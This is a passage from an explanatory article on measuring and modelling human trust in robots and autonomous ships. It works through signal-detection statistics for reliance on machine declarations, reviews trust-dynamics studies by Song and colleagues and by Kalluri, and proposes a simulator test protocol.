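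Reliance is closer to what matters for safety. Webb and Hunt suggest tracking how often people use a robot, how often they intervene and how quickly they decide. In an earlier experiment, their team deliberately interrupted communications and tracked the movements of 22 people who each worked with two robots. Changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust," and also said that the robot's failure to come would have killed them in a real gas leak.

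Behaviour has causes other than trust, though. Of the 20 people who said they had promised not to freeze Echo, 90% never froze it, compared with about 52% of the rest. They may have held back more because they kept promises or were trusting by nature than because of what they thought of Echo. A frightening situation can likewise affect heart rate, skin response and eye movements whether or not the person trusts the robot.

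### Why 91% reliance can hide poor judgement

Even a perfect record of reliance can reassure for the wrong reason. Suppose an operator receives 100 declarations, 90 of them true, and responds as follows.

| | True declarations | False declarations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| Rejected | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Of 100 declarations, 90 were true. The operator relied on 91, so his trust seemed almost perfectly calibrated even though he believed six of the ten false ones. He made the right choice 89 times, one fewer than if he had relied on every declaration.

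The measure of discrimination from the experiments on transparency, usually written d′ ("d prime"), shows how well he told them apart:

d′ = z(85/90) − z(6/10) = 1.59 − 0.25 = 1.34

A d′ of zero would mean that he relied on true and false declarations equally often. Someone who relied on 91 declarations picked at random would have the same reliance rate as he does and would believe about nine of the ten false ones. Someone with perfect knowledge who had to rely on 91 would also have that rate, but would believe only one false declaration.

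His bias is −½ × (1.59 + 0.25), or −0.92, so he leans heavily towards belief. Whether he leans too far depends on how much is lost through each kind of error. In the warehouse, where believing a false declaration wastes five minutes and doubting a true one wastes one, he loses 35 minutes over the 100 cases. He would lose 50 by believing every declaration and 90 by doubting every one. With the officer's losses for each error, he would lose 610 units, more than three times the 180 he would lose by doubting every declaration.

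He could do better at sea by demanding more evidence before relying on a declaration, even if he got no better at telling true declarations from false ones. If the usual bell-curve model holds, his best policy with the same d′ would be to rely on about 27% of true declarations and 3% of false ones, for an average loss of about 157 units. That is only slightly better than doubting every declaration. To gain much more from the declarations, he would have to discriminate better.

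### Models of how trust changes

A single test measures trust at one moment, but people meet the same machines for months, so several researchers have tried to model how trust develops. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) attributes one approach to Guo and Yang. It uses the same kind of Beta distribution as the officer's estimate above, but to describe the trust people actually have, and it sorts them into those who update rationally, those who oscillate and those who disbelieve. A model of this kind could describe an overreaction by counting each failure as, say, five. After 40 successes and one failure, trust would then drop to 41/47, or 87%, when the record warrants 95.3%. Comparing a person's actual trust with the trust the record warrants over time would show when they trust the machine too much or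 too little.

Song and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, collected data on trust in autonomous ships by showing 26 seafarers simulated encounters in which another ship approached from starboard. The seafarers believed that software was steering their ship, but an experienced operator was steering it according to a script. Their ship turned to starboard early, at the usual time or at the last moment, or it turned to port, against the collision rules. It always avoided the other ship.

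After each run, participants rated how much they had trusted the ship at each of five stages. Trust rose slightly during routine navigation, fell when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. Participants trusted a starboard turn at the usual time significantly more than a port turn. Those with less than five years' experience reported high and fairly stable trust, while those with more than eight years reported trust that started lower and gradually fell.

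These changes were modest. Average ratings at the five stages ranged from 3.62 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5. Ratings for choosing the manoeuvre and carrying it out correlated at 0.90, perhaps partly because participants gave both from memory after the run. Participants only watched and couldn't take over, and the ship never failed, so the study didn't test whether their trust would have led them to intervene at the right times. Still, their lower trust in a ship that breaks the rules suggests that they noticed something relevant.

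Song and colleagues then built a Bayesian network, a model in which each stage of trust depends on the one before. In the model, age, experience and type of vessel affect initial trust, and the ship's manoeuvre affects trust when the ship makes its decision. They calculated most of the probabilities from the same 26 people's ratings and took the others from industry statistics or expert judgement. They also varied the parameters by 30% to find which affected the model's results most. Neither this test nor agreement with those ratings would show that the model can predict other seafarers' trust.

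Kalluri compared an agent-based simulation with a broader benchmark, a meta-analysis of human-robot experiments by Hancock and colleagues. In the simulation, people and robots are separate agents that work on tasks, and each person's trust rises or falls with the outcomes. Four of the eight simulated correlations fell within the published intervals, including the correlation between reliability and trust (0.59 in the simulation and 0.60 in the meta-analysis). The simulation also ranked the eight influences in roughly the same order as the meta-analysis.

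This is weaker validation than it seems, because Kalluri had used the same meta-analysis to set some of the simulation's parameters. A correlation also doesn't measure calibration, since it would stay the same if everyone's trust rose by 20 points. Kalluri acknowledges that the published experiments can't confirm the shape of the simulated trust curves over time.

Average trust was highest, at 73, in a scenario with robots that were only 40% reliable, and lowest, at 38, with robots that were 90% reliable. Kalluri concludes that trust does not always match performance, but the difference mostly reflects the starting values the programmer chose, which were 70 in the first scenario and 20 in the second. The gap shrank from 50 points to 35 during the run. The rise in trust in the unreliable robots is more surprising, because the simulation made each failure count for more than each success. Even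 so, total gains exceeded total losses in every scenario. Kalluri interprets this as a limit on the usual finding that trust is easier to lose than to gain. It could equally mean that the simulated people are too forgiving, and only experiments with real people could settle which.

### A test protocol

To find out whether officers can judge declarations, researchers could run a simulator test along the following lines. The numbers are illustrations.

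Test designers should first define reliance as an action, such as holding course beyond an agreed distance. The false declarations should include mistakes, faults and lies, and each needs some evidence that could expose it in time, such as a radar track that doesn't fit the message. Otherwise the test will measure only luck. Some true declarations should also look slightly odd, so that officers who reject everything unusual will sometimes be wrong.

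Participants should know that declarations may be false, but not when or how often. If they are warned of a particular failure, the study can measure how well they check when told to, but not whether they would have checked anyway. The researchers should analyse each person's first failure separately because people are more careful afterwards, as the pedestrians in Leeds were.

The share of false declarations should be realistic, probably lower than the 25% to 37.5% in the transparency experiments. Nobody yet knows the real figure for autonomous ships, so it would make sense to test several low rates.

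Discrimination is hard to measure when false declarations are rare. In the example above, the operator believed six of ten false declarations. The 95% confidence interval for the rate at which he believes false declarations runs from 26% to 88%, which puts d′ between about 0.4 and 2.2 even if the rate at which he believes true ones is known exactly. If he believed 60 of 100 false declarations, the interval for the rate would narrow to between 50% and 70%. But if only 2% of declarations are false, collecting 100 false ones takes about 5,000 declarations.

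One solution is to have 100 officers each handle 50 declarations, one of them false. This measures the group under realistic conditions, but each officer sees too few false declarations to be measured individually. To measure individuals, the researchers could add a second session with 50 true and 50 false declarations. They should report its results separately, because officers who meet so many falsehoods will become more suspicious than they would be at sea. If someone believes none or all of the false declarations, d′ becomes infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each of the four cells in the table.

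The same test could settle part of the argument about repairing trust. After the first failure, half the officers would receive an apology and half a neutral status report. The researchers would fix the fault for half of each group and leave it in place for the rest. If an apology increases reliance just as much when the fault remains, it is restoring trust that the machine's reliability doesn't justify.

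Finally, the officers should take the test again after training, with new encounters so that they can't rely on remembered answers. A comparison group should get the same amount of practice without the training, and both groups should repeat the test some months later to see whether any improvement lasts. The researchers would need nearly 100 independent false cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of false declarations believed.

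They should report both rates, because training can reduce belief in false declarations in two quite different ways.

| | True declarations relied on | False declarations believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94% | 60% | 1.3 |
| After training that only makes officers warier | 80% | 31% | 1.3 |
| After training that teaches a useful check | 94% | 30% | 2.1 |

At the crossing, with 10% of declarations false, wariness alone would reduce the average loss by 43% and the useful check by 49%, so either kind of training would be worth having. In the warehouse, the useful check would still reduce the average loss by 43%, but wariness would reduce it by only about 4%, because needless waiting would offset most of the benefit.
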